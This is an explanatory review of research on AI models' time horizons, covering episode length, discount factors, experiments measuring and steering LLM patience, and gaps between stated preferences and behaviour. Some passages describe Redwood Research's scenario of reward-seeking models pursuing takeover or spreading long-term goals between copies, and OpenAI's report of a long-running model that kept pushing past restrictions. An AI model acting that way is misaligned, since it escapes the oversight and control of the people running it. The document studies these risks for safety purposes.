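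Episodes may also get longer. Companies want help with aims such as making a profit over a year, so Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train models for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that can act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. This is consistent with Shah's estimate, since developers can train a model on short runs and then leave it running for longer. But his estimate describes what developers do or plan to do, which could change.

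Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode can be longer or shorter than one transcript. If developers give one score to a product that many separate runs helped to make, all those runs belong to the same episode. If they score a model's work and its later review of that work separately, a transcript containing both has two episodes.

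In deployment there may be no reward, and a model that wants reward on the current episode has to guess when the episode ends. That guess can change its behavior even if its goal stays the same. If it expects a score as soon as it finishes a small task, it has little time to do anything drastic. Redwood Research considers a takeover a much more plausible way to get a high score if the model treats the whole deployment as one episode.

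Goals could also change during deployment. Redwood Research describes a scenario where one copy of a model adopts an ambitious long-term goal and passes it to others through persistent memory, shared context or continued training, so the goal has to arise only once. The first copy might pick up the goal by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task. It might also notice that seeking reward makes no sense outside training and start to reflect on what else to pursue.

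Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative. Its example is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This shows that a strange trait can spread between copies of a model, but it doesn't show a model developing longer-term goals.

Conversely, a short-sighted model can do useful long-range work under an overseer who can recognise good steps, as in MONA. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that helps someone make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, even though it optimises only for the reward for its latest suggestion. But he agrees with critics that people could fairly easily turn such a powerful system into a dangerous long-term optimiser.

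### Reward for the episode or return for the action

Shah's prediction does not specify exactly what a reward-seeking model would seek. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that seeks high reward on the whole episode from one that chooses each action only for that action's own return, the discounted sum G_t.

When training gives a single reward at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, the two motives lead to the same behaviour. At γ = 1, every action's return equals the final reward, so training cannot favour one motive over the other.

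With other rewards, the two motives can favour different actions. If the choice is between 1 point now and 5 points in 20 steps, the return at γ_train = 0.9 is higher for taking the single point, while the undiscounted total for the episode is higher for waiting. The motives can also differ at γ = 1 if each action gets its own approval score, as in MONA. Redwood Research adds that some algorithms limit the size of the update for each action separately, which can create slight conflicts between actions in the same episode.

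A model whose actions each seek their own return may be safer, because a single action is hardly enough for a takeover and actions with separate aims would have to cooperate. However, Redwood Research thinks the arguments that cooperation would be difficult are very fragile. It also finds this motive less plausible if an action is a single token, since a token leaves little room for working out how to raise its own return.

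*Fitness-Seekers* also suggests a way to test how far into the future a model's goals extend. Developers would truthfully offer the model full control of its own training inside an isolated container. A model that optimizes only for reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, since it gives no weight to what happens afterwards. A model with long-range goals should decline, because misbehaving might stop the developers from deploying it. The test works only if the model treats the offer as real, and training the model to pass might only teach it to treat such offers as false.

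### Choices between sooner and later money

Most attempts to measure a model's patience use a method from economics in which the model chooses between money now and money later. In *EconEvals* (2025), models chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and another sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers found the annual interest rate that best explained each model's choices and scored how closely the choices followed it. At a delay of one year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was both more patient and more consistent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

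Some models appear implausibly patient. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end. Four of them (o3-mini, GPT-4.0, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model) had discount factors above 1. Taken literally, this means that money is worth more the later it arrives. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) estimated a yearly discount factor of 1.034 from a language model's advice on saving and spending. At that rate, a benefit 20 years away would count almost twice as much as the same benefit today.

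A discount factor above 1 has no effective horizon, because the weights on later periods grow without limit. The more likely explanation is that the economic model does not describe the language model's advice. When a simulated person lost their job and about half their income, the advice was to cut spending by a similar proportion. A patient saver in the economic model would have drawn on savings and hardly cut spending.

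*Utility Engineering* finds that a hyperbolic curve fits GPT-4o's answers well and concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve alone cannot establish this, because the weight also depends on the discount rate. If a reward loses half its value in a year, a hyperbolic discounter gives it 17% of its value after five years, while an exponential one gives it 3%. But a hyperbolic discounter that halves a reward's value in one month gives it less than 2% after five years, while an exponential discounter with a yearly γ of 0.95 gives it 77%.

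Other models fit neither curve. *Sparks of Rationality* varied the delay and the size of the premium for waiting, then fitted the probability that a model would choose the later sum. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, needed a smaller premium to choose the later sum when the delay was longer. The larger Qwen3-8B needed a larger premium for a longer delay, as expected, but discounted very little over short delays.

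Letting a model reason before it answers has no consistent effect either. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model favour the present more strongly but an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

### Changing a model's patience

If a model had a settled time preference, an instruction to be patient might shift it by a predictable amount. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. Each model saw eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the first one where it would wait. The researchers converted this answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, and compared the models' answers when told to be future-oriented with their answers when told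 to be present-oriented.

Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted by close to the largest possible amount. Both also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer on every trial, while answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama model varied widely. GPT-4o even became less patient when told to think about the future.

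The two responsive models were the ones Mazyaki and colleagues list as reasoning models. Every model had to reply with only a number, so the others may have had no opportunity to work out what the question meant. The scale was also too narrow to register the much greater patience that other studies report. If 0.95 is the factor for a four-week delay, as the 19-cent question suggests, even the most patient possible answer implies that delaying a payment by a year cuts its value by about half.

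Researchers can also try to change a model's patience by modifying its internals. *Temporal Preference Concepts* used several methods to look for the parts of a small Qwen model that affect its choices between sooner and later rewards. The results pointed to layers 17 to 35, the upper half of the network, with an important component at layer 24. Within these layers, representations of time spans from seconds to centuries formed clusters ordered by length. At layer 26, a simple classifier could identify the model's preference with 99% accuracy.

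The best layer for changing the preference was different from the layer where it was easiest to read. Interventions at layers 19 to 22 generally worked best, and the one described earlier, which made long-term answers more likely, was at layer 22. When the researchers let the model write freely, the same method shifted its answers toward either urgent problems or strategic planning, but stronger interventions made the writing worse.

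This suggests that a model's internal representation of time affects its answers. But the same part of the network also carried information about whether a chain of reasoning was reliable, so it is not specific to patience. The steering experiments covered one small model, and none tested whether the intervention changes how long an agent keeps working or which investments it makes during a task.

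Three of these studies tested versions of Qwen3-4B. In one, the model was more patient than people and kept its preference when the researchers swapped the order of the options, as long as there was no deadline. In another it required less compensation for longer delays, and in the third it barely responded to instructions about time. A single discount factor could not summarise all three results.

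### Why stated choices may not predict conduct

Money is a poor substitute for reward in tests of a model's patience, because money can earn interest. Someone who can earn 5% should take $100 today over $104 next year, however much they care about next year. A model may give an impatient-looking answer for the same reason. *EconEvals* partly addresses this problem with separate tests that give the model an interest rate and check whether it can do the calculation.

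A model may also describe itself without knowing much about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24 on the paper's measure). Questions about capable AI agents in general worked about as well as questions about the model itself. Yet in agentic tests, nearly all the reliably measurable variation in behaviour was specific to individual models. Answers based on what AI systems are generally like are therefore least informative about agentic behaviour, where they would matter most.

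In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose the outcome they had ranked highest in more than 60% of their answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences seem to predict what else a model says better than they predict its effort, and a long-running agent's time horizon would show mainly in its effort.

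Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in games. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen sets of choices about money, fairness and the environment, and then had them play three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. All three models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own in the questionnaires but gave it almost no weight in the games.

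The gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot fully explain it. These preferences were not about time, but a similar gap could easily exist for patience. Preferences inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others, which suggests that researchers should estimate an agent's horizon from its behaviour in tasks.

An agent that discounts heavily can look like one that fails to plan, so Abels and colleagues use separate parameters for discounting and planning. Suppose an agent takes 1 point now instead of 5 points in 20 steps. It may have planned ahead with γ = 0.9, or it may have considered only the next step. Shortening the delay to 10 steps would distinguish the two, because an agent planning ahead with γ = 0.9 would wait for the 5 points, while one considering only the next step would still take the 1 point. Even with such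 variations, Abels and colleagues caution that their method does not guarantee that what a model values can be uniquely separated from how it makes decisions.

### When a model runs for longer than its tests

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built to work on its own for very long periods had taken unwanted actions during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had not revealed this behavior. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and OpenAI paused access to it.

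The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training them specifically to remember made them follow the instructions for longer. Short episodes give a model little practice at this because they never require it to follow an instruction from the previous day, and changing γ would not provide that practice.

Longer runs can reveal failures even if a model's preferences stay the same. If a model makes a certain mistake once in every 1,000 steps on average, the mistake will appear in only about 5% of 50-step tests but in more than 99% of 5,000-step runs. A sequence of actions can also lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, although each action looks acceptable on its own. OpenAI therefore argues that evaluations should match real use in run length as well as in the kinds of task.

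Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

The discount factor may have contributed to the model's persistence. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on AppWorld, agents trained at γ = 1 kept working for more turns than agents trained at γ = 0.95. But longer training episodes, harder tasks or greater ability could also make a model more persistent, and OpenAI did not compare models that differed only in γ. OpenAI's account is evidence of a mismatch in length between tests and real use, but the effect of γ is unknown.
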